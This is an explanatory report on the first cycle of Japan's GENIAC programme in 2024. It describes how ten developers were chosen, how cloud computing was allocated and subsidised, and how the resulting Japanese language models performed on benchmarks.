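# GENIAC's first cycle in 2024: the developers chosen, the computing power they received and the models they built

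## How the developers were chosen and what they promised

GENIAC, short for Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, is a Japanese government programme that helps companies and research institutes in Japan train their own AI models, mainly by paying for computing power. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs it with the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state agency that funds industrial research. The first cycle lasted from February to August 2024 and supported ten developers, seven from a first call for applications and three from a second. Three more cycles have followed, the latest with 16 projects chosen in June 2026, according to METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026).

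METI worried that Japan had too little computing power for AI and was coming to depend on foreign suppliers. It set out both concerns in *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について* (2024), a slide deck on the government's efforts to strengthen AI development. About 3,000 users shared ABCI, the country's largest computer for AI, which had a capacity of 0.8 exaflops (0.8 billion billion calculations a second). Developers of the world's most advanced models seemed to have used more than ten times that capacity. Japan also ran a deficit of 5.4 trillion yen in digital services in 2023, and METI expected it to widen if the country came to rely entirely on AI from abroad.

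METI's *競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発に係る事前調査について* (2023), a notice that sounded out possible applicants, argued that generative AI was too young for anyone to specify in advance what to build or who should build it. The ministry therefore planned to invite ideas widely and narrow them down afterwards.

The money came from an existing fund for communications technology beyond today's 5G networks. METI justified this use of the fund by calling generative AI a "killer application" for such networks. METI finances the fund and writes the research plan, while NEDO runs the calls for proposals and pays the grants. Both take part in choosing the developers. Much of the daily work went to a contractor. NEDO's *生成ＡＩ基盤モデルの開発のあり方に関する調査* lists the contractor's duties as managing each developer's computing time, running a developer community and helping the review committees with administration.

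Following the developers' proposals requires some vocabulary. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers; 100B means 100 billion of them and 1T means a trillion. Training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training from scratch starts from random values, whereas continued pre-training trains an existing model further on new text, here mostly Japanese. In a mixture of experts (MoE), only some of the model's parts work on each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. Hallucinations are plausible but false statements in a model's output. JGLUE and Jaster are two sets of Japanese-language tests, and Nejumi is a public leaderboard that compares models' scores in Japanese.

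### The two calls

The first call ran from 10 November to 11 December 2023, according to METI's *Call for Applicants Starts for Supporting the Development of Generative AI Foundation* (2023). The seven winners, announced on 2 February 2024, were a mixed group:

- ABEJA, which helps companies to digitise their operations
- Sakana AI, a start-up whose founders were well-known deep-learning researchers
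- the National Institute of Informatics (NII), which took part under its parent body, the Research Organization of Information and Systems
- Stockmark, a seller of software for finding and analysing business information
- Turing, a self-driving start-up
- the University of Tokyo
- Preferred Elements, a subsidiary of the AI company Preferred Networks

Development began on 15 February. One day later NEDO opened the second call, which closed on 18 March. The three developers added on 17 May were ELYZA, which builds language models for office work; Kotoba Technologies, a speech AI start-up; and the computer maker Fujitsu. They started on 24 May but had to finish on 15 August like everyone else, so they had less than three months while the others had six. The second call's budget was also far smaller, at 1 billion yen compared with 8.45 billion for the first.

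METI's 2023 notice contained provisional criteria for the first call. NEDO kept most of them in the rules of the second, NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発（助成）」に係る公募要領* (2024). Reviewers had to ask whether a project fitted the programme's purpose and respected the intellectual property in data and existing models. They also looked at novelty, feasibility, the team's record with foundation models and large GPU systems, the likely market and the plan for reaching it. (GPUs are the chips on which developers train AI models.)

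Reviewers gave the most weight to performance and openness. For performance, they considered whether applicants had set ambitious numerical targets for test scores, the amount of training data and the number of parameters. That probably encouraged some of the very large models in the proposals. Openness meant publishing models, code, data or details of the work, though METI and NEDO did not require it. Developers without a track record could still apply, and reviewers would then look more closely at the novelty of their ideas.

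The second call added that, for developers of specialised models, reviewers would give extra weight to market size and to how concrete the business plan was. Two of the three winners, Kotoba and Fujitsu, proposed specialised models.

Applications in the second call went through two reviews, one at METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau and one at NEDO, with outside experts from universities, research institutes and companies. A NEDO committee on contracts and grants then made the final decision. Prospective reviewers saw each project's title, lead researcher and main technical points beforehand so they could declare a competing interest. Companies earned bonus points for official certificates of good working conditions and for announcing pay rises. NEDO made the selection in private and would not answer questions about it.

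The number of developers that applied is hard to establish. NEDO's official list of the first seven, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発」実施予定先一覧*, gives only names and project titles, and METI's slides on the two calls have no application figures either. These documents also don't name the first cycle's reviewers. NEDO did name the six-member panel for the July 2025 cycle in *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」採択審査委員会委員一覧*. The panel included a University of Tokyo professor and employees of two suppliers to AI developers, Nvidia and Weights & Biases.

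### The projects and their targets

In its research plan, METI asked for models with a clear advantage in international comparison but let each applicant choose how to measure it. Developers could not train on the question sets of standard tests such as Jaster, since a model trained on them can score well without being any better. Testing was compulsory for language models and required as far as possible for other kinds.

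The table gives the ten projects with their main targets, drawn from the one-page project sheets in NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発*. The titles are translations.

| Developer | Call | Project | Main measurable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABEJA | First | A general language model as the basis for specialised ones | Top test score against existing open models of about 100B |
| Sakana AI | First | Efficient foundation models for autonomous agent systems | No figure; small models with high performance and low cost |
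| NII | First | An open GPT-3-class language model strong in Japanese | 175B parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, about half of them Japanese |
| Stockmark | First | A foundation model with far fewer hallucinations, for business uses that demand rigour | At least 90% correct on business questions where ChatGPT scored 40%; JGLUE score level with GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Turing | First | A multimodal foundation model for fully autonomous driving | No score; training material to include some 10,000 hours of driving video |
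| University of Tokyo | First | Open foundation models with varied Japanese abilities | Eight models of 10B and one of 50B; 100 people to gain development experience |
| Preferred Elements | First | Large multimodal foundation models of 100B and 1T parameters | A 100B model among the world's best on some tasks; a trial of 1T pre-training |
| ELYZA | Second | A large Japanese foundation model made by combining models, with semi-automatic data creation | No figure; a general model to match leading global ones |
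| Kotoba Technologies | Second | An end-to-end speech foundation model | Up to 7B parameters, trained on several hundred thousand hours of Japanese and English speech |
| Fujitsu | Second | A language model capable of logical reasoning | Ten points above the world's best results on named tests |

The targets varied widely, and Fujitsu's was the easiest to check. The company wanted to build two models around knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of things and the relations between them. One model would turn ordinary text into a graph, and the other would answer questions by reasoning over it. Fujitsu aimed to beat the best existing result by ten points on each of five tests: two of extracting relations from text, one in English and one in Japanese, two of answering questions that take several steps, and one of predicting legal judgments.

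Stockmark (2024) announced a 100B model, trained from scratch, that would reduce hallucinations by 90% or more. The project sheet instead set a target of 90% correct answers, compared with ChatGPT's 40%. If every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, reducing wrong answers from 60% to 10% cuts hallucinations by about 83%, so a model could meet the project sheet's target but miss the one in the press release. Stockmark's target also depended on a set of business questions, whereas Fujitsu could cite established tests.

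NII committed itself to a size and a quantity of text, not to a score. It could therefore complete its plan in full and still end up with a mediocre model. The University of Tokyo had a different purpose again, since training people was half the point. Eight teams of company staff, researchers and students would each build a 10B model, trying out different model shapes and ways of splitting text into tokens, and the best team, with a few others, would go on to the 50B model. (The "14 to 50 million parameters" in one of METI's English event reports is evidently a mistake; METI has 10B and 50B in its own project sheet.)

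Sakana AI and ELYZA proposed reasonable methods but gave no numerical targets, which left them a lot of room to declare success. Sakana AI planned to use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, along with MoE and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. ELYZA also planned to use MoE, together with specifically Japanese data and training on feedback.

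### What each agreed to publish

Publication was not a condition of support, but all ten developers promised to publish something. NII went furthest, promising to release its model, code and know-how on terms that allow commercial use, and to include its discussions and failures. The University of Tokyo promised all nine of its models, with source code and know-how, and ABEJA promised the same for its own work. Preferred Elements promised the pre-trained 100B model, some code for adapting it, and what it learned from multimodal and 1T training.

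The other developers promised to release less. Sakana AI would publish models and know-how, but only the code needed to run the models. Stockmark's promise did not include source code, and Turing would release only some of its models. ELYZA promised to release part of its models and know-how. Fujitsu planned to put some of its results, including code for using the models, on the public repositories Hugging Face and GitHub. Kotoba would give the weights (the trained parameters) of a small model to academic institutions and, under conditions, to companies, while selling access to its speech technology.

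The project sheets have boxes for source code, models and know-how, but none for training data. Outsiders cannot repeat a training run without the data, even when they have the finished model. NII was again a partial exception because its open study group, LLM-jp, already had a policy of publishing data as well as models.

### The developer community

METI's research plan required the selected developers to take an active part in a developer community, which first met on 9 February 2024, a few days before the computing work began. METI's *GENIAC Community Kickoff Event!* (2024) describes two groups. In one, the selected developers would exchange practical knowledge about training and testing. The other was open to developers who had not won support, so that the benefits would spread beyond the grant holders. The developers talked on the messaging service Slack, and the organisers planned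 to collect good practice from these discussions in a shared archive.

The contractor was also to circulate test results among the participants in Japanese and English, and to find organisations with useful data and introduce them to the participants. METI planned seminars with foreign technology companies and events where developers could meet companies that might use their models.

METI wanted developers to report failures as well as successes, which is a lot to ask of competitors. Some did. At an online meeting on 21 May 2024, covered in METI's *Kick Off Meeting for Selected Projects from February 2024 Call* (2024), four of the first seven described their troubles:

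- At ABEJA, the measure of the model's error had gradually turned into "not a number", and training could not continue properly until engineers switched to a different 16-bit number format.
- Stockmark's model had learned more slowly than expected at first, so the team raised the share of Japanese text in the second half of training. It advised others to decide in advance what to do when a server fails.
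- Preferred Elements had coped with repeated interruptions from maintenance and faults in the cloud service.
- Turing had found that models and data "do not scale easily" and suggested starting small.

The timing was good because ELYZA, Kotoba and Fujitsu attended the meeting and began work three days later. However, some of the advice concerned Google's cloud, and the newcomers were about to use Microsoft's. METI's account of the meeting does not show whether anyone changed their plans because of it. METI's *Final Presentation Session Held for GENIAC Cycle 1 Developers!* (2024) records that awards at the final presentations in September 2024 recognized contributions to the community as well as technical work.

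### Who was chosen again

Five of the ten developers led projects in the next cycle, which started in October 2024 and had 20 places. NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発」実施予定先一覧* includes ABEJA, Kotoba, Stockmark, Turing and Preferred Elements (jointly with Preferred Networks). NII returned as the research partner of DataGrid, which works on image and video models.

NEDO chose the same five groups again in July 2025, when it selected 24 projects. Preferred Networks was now listed under its own name in NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*. By June 2026, only three of the original participants were among the 16 listed in NEDO's *「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*: ABEJA, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI, which was returning for the first time since 2024.

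ABEJA and the Preferred Networks group have won support in all four cycles. The University of Tokyo, ELYZA and Fujitsu have not led a project since the first cycle. NEDO lists only the winners, so its lists don't show whether these three applied again and were rejected or did not apply.

The projects have become more specialised, in line with METI's announcement that it would put more emphasis on practical use from the second cycle on. ABEJA, which began with a general language model, is now developing an AI agent for car maintenance, and Preferred Networks is working on a model of materials. Turing and Stockmark have moved to newer parts of GENIAC. METI lists Turing in its programme for robot foundation models, which covers autonomous driving, and Stockmark in one that prepares manufacturing and other data for use by AI.

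## How computing power was divided and paid for

GENIAC's first cycle paid only for computing power, so developers had to cover salaries and data themselves. Support was measured in GPU nodes, which are servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. A node-month is one node reserved for one month. METI reserved nodes in bulk, from Google Cloud for the first call and from Microsoft Azure for the second. Each developer then paid the cloud company, and NEDO's grant covered all or part of the bill. Developers had to follow instructions from METI and its contractor on which cloud to use, when to use it and how much to use.

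This arrangement sent public money to two American companies, although METI had set up the programme partly because it worried about relying on foreign suppliers. METI was also trying to increase supply at home, with 156.6 billion yen for computing centres in Japan in its supplementary budget for fiscal 2023, compared with 29 billion for speeding up AI development. The centres took time to build, and by March 2025, according to METI, companies had installed about 9.8 of the 60 exaflops it expected by March 2028.

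### The first call's slots

In an annex to the first call, METI offered applicants a choice of three blocks of computing power, called slots A, B and C. Each node was a Google A3 machine, provisionally priced at 14 million yen a month, or about 2,400 yen an hour per chip. The price included a 10% margin for storage, other services and exchange-rate changes.

| Slot | Nodes | Months | Chips | Node-months | Cost at the provisional price |
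|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 6 | 400 | 300 | 4.2 billion yen |
| B | 32 | 2 | 256 | 64 | 896 million yen |
| C | 31 | 2 | 248 | 62 | 868 million yen |

Slots B and C both covered the last two months of the project, but METI warned that it might change their dates and the number of nodes after the review.

Applicants with more ambitious plans could request support for up to 100 nodes if they explained how they would use them, but they could not request more months. At the provisional price, 100 nodes for six months would have cost 8.4 billion yen, almost the entire budget for the first call, so only a developer with a two-month slot could realistically have expected close to 100 nodes.

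On the day METI announced the seven winners, Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide 8.4 B. Yen in Aid for Generative AI Development* (2024) reported 8.4 billion yen in aid and said the winners would use the equipment "virtually for free". METI's more exact figure is 8.45 billion yen. The programme covered the full cost for start-ups and small and medium-sized companies, and half for large companies.

### The second call's conditions

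The second call replaced the slots with a limit of 60 Microsoft nodes, or 480 chips, per developer for about three months. METI warned that contracts and setup would take around a week of that time. Reviewers would also check whether the number of nodes requested suited the work. Applicants had to ask METI for the provisional price, which was not in the annex.

Developers had to keep the same number of nodes for the whole period and pay for them even when they were unused. A company could apply for 30 nodes throughout, but not for 30 in the first month only, or for 30 that later rose to 40. This was awkward for AI developers, who often run small experiments before one large training run. If they started small, as Turing advised, they would have paid for nodes they weren't using.

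The second call was also less generous. NEDO paid two thirds of the computing costs for smaller companies and academic institutions, and half for other companies, so Fujitsu, a large company, had to find about half the money itself. Only the first call fully funded smaller companies, although METI's 2025 overview of the programme lists full funding for them across the whole first cycle. In joint research with academic institutions, NEDO could still pay the partner's full computing costs. It could also ask for some or all of the grant back if a project made money, and it required annual reports on commercial progress for five years.

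The second call capped grants at 1 billion yen in total, although NEDO said the cap might rise. At Google's provisional price, 60 nodes for three months would have cost 2.52 billion yen, and a two-thirds grant would have been 1.68 billion, well over the cap. If Microsoft charged a similar price, 1 billion yen in grants would have supported between 36 and 48 nodes in total for three developers. They therefore probably received far fewer than the limit of 60 nodes each.

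### If a developer rented more than its share

Developers could rent extra nodes at their own expense. This created a problem for NEDO, because a company with a large contract might get a lower price per node but claim its grant at the standard price.

Normally, the limit on eligible costs was the standard price multiplied by the number of node-months that NEDO supported. The standard price was the market price of a node plus 10%. For developers that rented more than their share, NEDO also calculated a second figure, Y:

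Y = X × (m × t) / (M × T)

Here X is the developer's actual bill, M is the number of nodes it rented and T is the number of months, while m and t are the numbers of nodes and months that NEDO had agreed to support. Y is therefore the supported part of the bill, and NEDO used it as the limit if it was lower than the normal limit.

For example, a developer with slot B, which covered 32 nodes for two months, might have rented 64 nodes for four months at a total cost of 3.2 billion yen. NEDO would have supported 64 of the 256 node-months, or a quarter, so Y would have been 800 million yen. The normal limit at the provisional price was 896 million yen, so NEDO would have used the lower figure and benefited from the discount. If the total cost had been 3.84 billion yen, Y would have been 960 million yen and the normal limit would have applied.

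The second call used the same formula, and NEDO then paid two thirds or half of the eligible costs. Developers that also used other chips first had to express them as an equivalent number of H100 nodes.

### How long a training run would take

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. By this rule, training NII's planned model would take 6 × 175 billion parameters × 1.35 trillion tokens, or about 1.42 × 10²⁴ operations.

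An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a reasonable assumption is 40% of the maximum, or 396 trillion. At that rate, NII's plan would take about 104 days on slot A's 400 chips, well within six months. It would take 162 days on slot B's 256 chips, but that slot lasted only about 60 days, enough to train on little more than a third of NII's text.

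One first-cycle project provides a check on the 40%. *PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Preferred Elements reached about 540 trillion operations a second on each chip. That is 55% of the maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, but the company did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, and it is only 27% of the 8-bit maximum of 1,979 trillion. Even at this speed, NII's plan would have needed 76 days on slot A and 119 on slot B.

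NII ran out of time to finish training its final model, which had 172 billion parameters. It completed about 400 billion tokens within the project, according to NEDO's summary of the results, *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築・事業成果概要*. NII did this part on Google Cloud and continued on machines from the Japanese company Sakura Internet. At 40% of the maximum, 400 billion tokens would take 47 days on slot B or 30 on slot A. This is consistent with a two-month slot but doesn't prove that NII had one.

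### What each developer received

Shares of computing power are documented for only three of the ten developers, two of them in the interim reports of May 2024, which METI summarised. Stockmark trained its model on 48 nodes, and Turing planned to use 35 nodes from mid-June.

The third is a grant of about 700 million yen, mainly for computing costs, that ABEJA (2024) told investors it expected. It had left both the costs and the grant out of its forecast for the year. At the provisional price of 14 million yen per node-month, the grant would pay for 50 node-months, or 25 nodes for two months. That is somewhat less than slot C, but ABEJA's figure was a round number and the final price may have been lower.

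The shares of computing power that went to Sakana AI, NII, the University of Tokyo and Preferred Elements are unpublished, as are those of all three developers in the second call.

METI might have given one of the first seven developers slot A for six months. Slots B and C would each have gone to three of the others in turn, for two months each. This would take 113 nodes at any one time and 678 node-months in all. At the provisional price it would cost 9.49 billion yen, about 12% over the budget, but without the 10% margin it would cost 8.63 billion, which is close to the budget. This plan is inferred from the slots, and no official source confirms it.

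Several dates support it:

- Preferred Elements began training in February and had work planned until 15 August. Only slot A lasted that long. At the speed that Abe and colleagues measured, the company's 2 trillion tokens would take about 64 days on 400 chips, and it had almost finished pre-training by mid-May.
- Stockmark had a trained model to show by 21 May, which suggests that it was in the first two-month period.
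- NII's 172B model began training in April, according to LLM-jp (2025), the study group behind it. The second period would have started in the middle of that month.
- Turing's planned start in mid-June matches the beginning of the third period.

The numbers of nodes match the slots less well. Stockmark's 48 nodes and Turing's 35 each exceed the size of either slot B or slot C. If slot A was in use at the same time as Stockmark's nodes, only 15 of the 113 nodes would have been left for others. METI may have changed the slot sizes, as it had said it might, or the companies may have paid for some nodes themselves.

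The University of Tokyo's project fits the advertised slots even less well. NEDO dates it from April to August, and the university described a development period of about four months at METI's final presentations. That is twice as long as a short slot, although some of the time may have gone to preparation. METI probably did stagger the projects, but it does not seem to have kept to the slots it advertised.

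### Interruptions

Developers had their nodes for a fixed period, so interruptions were expensive. At the provisional price, a day without work would waste about 23 million yen on slot A and about 15 million on slot B. One failed server can halt a large training run, because all the nodes work on the same model and constantly exchange results. Engineers then have to restart from the last saved copy and repeat any work done since.

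The interim reports show that this was a common problem. Like Preferred Elements, ABEJA had trouble with Google Cloud, reporting failed nodes and communication errors. Stockmark stressed automatic recovery and warned future developers that the work was hard "both mentally and physically". Turing set up its machines with Google's HPC Toolkit, a collection of ready-made configurations for large computing systems, but still concluded that a reliable training environment was essential.

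METI's summary has no figures for the time lost, but the delay cannot have been disastrous for Preferred Elements, which almost completed a 100-billion-parameter model in three months.

### How later cycles changed the rules

The biggest change in the second cycle, which began in October 2024, was that developers had to find their own computing power. METI required every applicant to propose a supplier and give the amount, dates, price and state of negotiations. Applicants could choose how many nodes to use and for how long, within the six months. This removed the main drawback of the first cycle, because a team could now start with a few nodes and add more later.

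METI still offered to reserve nodes in bulk, this time from Amazon Web Services. Developers that took this option could have up to 100 nodes, but had to keep the number constant and pay for them whether or not they used them. An Amazon executive spoke at the cycle's interim meeting, where METI said the company provided resources and technology to the programme's developers.

In addition to training, NEDO began to cover data preparation that developers hired other companies to do, and the computing power needed to let outsiders try their models free of charge. Developers could not buy computing power from universities or public research institutes.

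For the third cycle, in 2025, METI ended the bulk option and left all the arrangements to applicants. METI kept this rule for the fourth cycle in 2026. In both cycles, applicants could allow for changes in the exchange rate when they estimated their costs. They could also reserve machines for longer than the project, but NEDO would not pay for the extra time.

In the second and third cycles, as in the second call of 2024, smaller companies received two thirds of their costs and large ones half. A start-up with a computing bill of 700 million yen would have had to pay about 233 million yen itself, whereas the first call would have covered the full amount. Developers gained more control over their computing power, but they also had to find scarce chips and agree a price themselves. Since reviewers now judged how firm these arrangements were, companies that already had good relations with a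 cloud provider probably had an advantage.

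## The four language models trained from scratch

Preferred Elements, Stockmark, the University of Tokyo and NII used their computing power to train general language models from scratch. This costs far more than adapting an existing model, but the developer controls all the training data and doesn't need another company's licence.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Terms of use |
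|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred Elements | PLaMo-100B | 100B | 2 trillion | Planned as free for research, paid for business |
| Stockmark | Stockmark-LLM-100b | 100B | 910 billion | MIT licence |
| University of Tokyo | Tanuki-8x8B | 47B, with 13B active for each token | 1.7 trillion | Apache 2.0 licence |
| NII | LLM-jp-3 172B | 172B | 2.1 trillion | Its own licence, with restrictions |

The MIT and Apache licences allow commercial use with few conditions.

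Two tests, Jaster and Japanese MT-Bench, appear repeatedly in the results. Jaster consists of questions that a program can mark, with scores from 0 to 1. In a "0-shot" test the model sees no worked examples first, and in a "4-shot" test it sees four. Japanese MT-Bench has open-ended questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding, and a version of GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten.

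### PLaMo-100B

Preferred Elements chose a design close to Meta's Llama models. Abe and colleagues describe two stages of training, with Japanese making up 30% of the first 1.5 trillion tokens and half of the last 0.5 trillion. Public datasets did not contain enough good Japanese text, so the company extracted about 460 billion tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and removed duplicates and low-quality text.

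Very large training runs can become unstable, so the team used QK normalization, which keeps values from growing too large in the layers that relate tokens to each other, and z-loss, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Training remained stable, but the team could not say whether these precautions were responsible, because a second run without them would have cost too much.

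Z-loss helped the team solve a problem in the model's final layer, which produces the scores for the next token. The team had used 8-bit arithmetic there to save time. The model did badly on tests, even though the usual measure of error looked normal. In smaller experiments, the team found that z-loss was much higher with 8-bit arithmetic than with 16-bit, so it switched the final layer to 16-bit.

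In its interim report, Preferred Elements (2024) gave PLaMo-100B a 4-shot Jaster score of 0.71 on 13 May, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4. The company then spent about two months on instruction training, which teaches a model to respond usefully to requests. It began with maths problems, because training on maths and other tasks together had worked less well. Next, PLaMo-100B generated eight answers to each prompt, and the team trained it to produce answers more like the best one than the worst. Finally, the team merged two versions of the model. The company did not use answers generated by proprietary models such as GPT-4.

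Preferred Elements had promised a model among the world's best on some tasks, and its finished model met that goal on Jaster. It scored 0.775 on the 4-shot test, just above GPT-4's 0.772, and 0.738 on the 0-shot test, where GPT-4 scored 0.722. NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*, a summary of the project's results, also puts it ahead of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

However, the lead over GPT-4 came entirely from one of Jaster's six categories, "fundamental analysis", which covers tasks such as marking the grammatical structure of a sentence. In the 4-shot test, PLaMo-100B scored 0.592 in that category and GPT-4 scored 0.405. Across the other five categories, GPT-4 averaged 0.846 and PLaMo-100B 0.812. Abe and colleagues name maths as the only category where their model fell short, but by their own figures it was also behind in question answering.

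The model did less well on Japanese MT-Bench, scoring 7.78 compared with 8.00 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.93 for GPT-4. It was good at writing and role-play but scored only 4.95 for coding. Preferred Elements tested its own model, and Weights & Biases supplied the other models' scores on both tests. The training data accidentally included eight questions from the English MT-Bench, but not their Japanese versions.

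The company made less progress on images and speech. It had planned to use LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures, and had to revise its goal for images after LAION was withdrawn. It still trained an add-on that let PLaMo-100B identify objects, write captions and answer questions about pictures. For speech, it connected the language model to an existing audio model and trained the combination to transcribe Japanese.

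Preferred Elements planned the one-trillion-parameter work as a trial and set aside the last month of the project for it. The company tested ways of training a mixture of experts and built software for spreading a model of that size over many machines. NEDO's summary gives neither a test score nor the number of tokens used, and the main result seems to have been the experience gained.

Preferred Elements published the base model, as promised, but smaller models soon matched it. In the second cycle the company used language models to create better training data and built models of 8B and 31B parameters. NEDO reports that the 8B model scored 0.63 on JMMLU, a test of knowledge in Japanese, compared with 0.57 for PLaMo-100B. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) found that the two models performed almost equally well overall and attributed this to the better data. The 8B model was about one twelfth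 the size, so it was much cheaper to run.

A joint project with a national research institute later produced more models, with 2B, 8B and 31B parameters, according to ABCI's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*. In June 2026 Preferred Networks (2026) announced an investment in Noetra, a company that METI and NEDO had selected to develop a multimodal model for robots.

### Stockmark's 100B model

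Stockmark trained a model the same size as PLaMo-100B on less than half as much text. The model used Llama 2's design, and its training data included business text that Stockmark had collected. The English text came from RedPajama, a public dataset, except its books section.

Stockmark's main difficulty was that its model learned slowly at first, which led the company to increase the proportion of Japanese text in its training data. METI's account of the interim report doesn't give the old and new proportions or show how much the change helped.

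Stockmark released the model on 16 May, only three months into the project, in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions (Stockmark, 2024). The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, worked with the company on the model.

NEDO reports that the model answered 90% of the Stockmark Business Questions correctly, which met the company's main target. Stockmark created the test itself and had trained the model on business text, which weakens the result as evidence. NEDO also says the model did much better than ChatGPT but gives no score for ChatGPT in the final comparison.

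NEDO also concludes that Stockmark had greatly reduced hallucinations. Accuracy measures this only indirectly, because a model that answers "I don't know" avoids hallucinating but gets no credit for it.

NEDO's summary gives no results for two of Stockmark's other goals. One was to match GPT-3.5 Turbo on JGLUE. The other was to teach the model about current events through further training, as planned in the press release that announced the project, *厳密さが要求されるビジネス用途で正答率90％超を実現へ ストックマーク 1,000億パラメータ規模の独自LLM開発を開始* (2024).

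Other developers took an interest in the model, which had been downloaded about 10,000 times by the time of NEDO's summary. In July 2024, Stockmark began working with Panasonic on ways to use it.

In the second cycle, Stockmark trained another 100B model on two trillion tokens of text and code, then added ten million image-text pairs so the model could read business documents. According to NEDO, this model beat GPT-4o on a Japanese test of reading charts and on Stockmark's own test of business slides. By August 2026, the computer supplier GDEP (2026) described Stockmark's main products as a service that helps companies introduce AI and an AI agent for research and development in manufacturing.

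### Tanuki and the team contest

The University of Tokyo departed furthest from its original plan, under which eight teams would each build a 10B model and the best team would then build a 50B one. Instead, seven teams competed to build the first models. According to NEDO, they had about 200 members, drawn from 700 people who had completed the university's course on language models. Volunteers also joined through an open call. METI reports that the project had 229 members by the end, more than twice the 100 people the university had promised to train.

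The winning team's 8B model became the starting point for the final one, Tanuki-8x8B. (A tanuki is a Japanese raccoon dog, and the members chose the name by vote.) The team used a method called upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts:

1. Copy the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, eight times to make eight "experts".
2. Add a router, a small component that chooses which experts work on each token.
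3. Continue training so that the experts become different from one another.

The rest of the model is shared, so the total is 47B parameters rather than 64B. The original model had about 7.5B parameters. Its published dimensions imply that 5.6B of these were in the feed-forward layers and 1.9B elsewhere. Eight sets of experts plus the shared part come to 8 × 5.6 + 1.9, or about 47B. Each token uses two experts, so the active part is 2 × 5.6 + 1.9, or about 13B, which matches the team's figure.

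The team compared the efficiency and risk of upcycling with those of training a mixture of experts from scratch. It did not publish a comparison with the planned 50B model, but upcycling likely had advantages over that plan. An ordinary 50B model would have needed nearly four times as much compute per training token, because compute depends on the number of active parameters. Upcycling also let the team reuse work from the contest and still end up with a model of almost the planned size. It was probably the safer choice, since the team had only about four months for the whole project.

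The team's other important decision was to have existing open models rewrite articles as summaries, essays, interviews, and questions and answers for use as training text. *Development of a Large Language Model Emphasizing Japanese Dialogue and Text Generation* (Nishizawa, Hatakeyama and colleagues, 2025) presents Tanuki as a model for conversation and writing. The team believed that web pages were poor preparation for this because users ask questions in a very different form. To get more varied material, it also had the models write from the viewpoint of people with different jobs and personalities.

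This synthetic text totaled 220 billion tokens, most of them used late in training. Nishizawa and colleagues saw a marked rise in the Japanese MT-Bench score after introducing it. Tanuki's parameters started from random values, as training from scratch requires, but some of what it learned came from other developers' models, including foreign ones.

NEDO reports a JGLUE score of 76, above that of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tanuki scored 0.57 on the Nejumi leaderboard, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.58, according to the University of Tokyo's *GENIAC プロジェクトにおいて、大規模言語モデル「Tanuki-8×8B」を開発・公開*. Weights & Biases' *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard3* explains that the overall score averages one score for language ability and another for qualities such as ethics and lack of bias. The university itself tested Tanuki. It warned that Japanese MT-Bench scores vary by 0.1 to 0.2 points from run to run, so small differences between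 models mean little.

Tanuki-8x8B's most favourable result came from a blind test in August 2024, in which people asked a question and chose the better of two unnamed models' answers. It came fourth of 13 models, behind GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and well ahead of PLaMo-100B. However, the judges were the developers and members of the laboratory's own community. Nishizawa and colleagues acknowledge this and the small sample as limitations. GPT-3.5 Turbo came last, even though its Nejumi score was almost identical to Tanuki's. Either the automatic tests did not reflect Tanuki's strength in conversation, or the judges liked the style the developers had trained it to use.

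The closest thing to an independent test is a March 2025 comparison by Stockmark, which Nishizawa and colleagues reproduce. Tanuki scored 7.23, apparently on Japanese MT-Bench. Four of the other five Japanese models scored higher, including CyberAgent's calm3-22b-chat at 7.40, which came out a month before Tanuki and had fewer than half as many parameters. Stockmark had an interest in the result too, since the comparison included its own new model, which came first with 8.0.

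The university published Tanuki along with the code and the seven teams' models. It has not replaced Tanuki with a newer model through GENIAC, and its team was still presenting the August 2024 version in May 2025.

### The model NII finished after the project

NII's model came from the LLM-jp study group. The group began with about 30 researchers in May 2023 and had more than 1,500 participants a year later, according to *LLM-jp* (2024). The model has 172B parameters, about 13 times as many as the group's earlier 13B releases. Unlike Tanuki, it uses all its parameters for every token.

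The group also gathered 3.6 trillion tokens of text and selected 2.1 trillion for training, more than the 1.35 trillion promised in its plan. The text was in Japanese, English, Chinese, Korean and programming languages. The extra text may have helped the final model, but it also meant that NII had completed less than a fifth of the training when the project ended on 15 August 2024.

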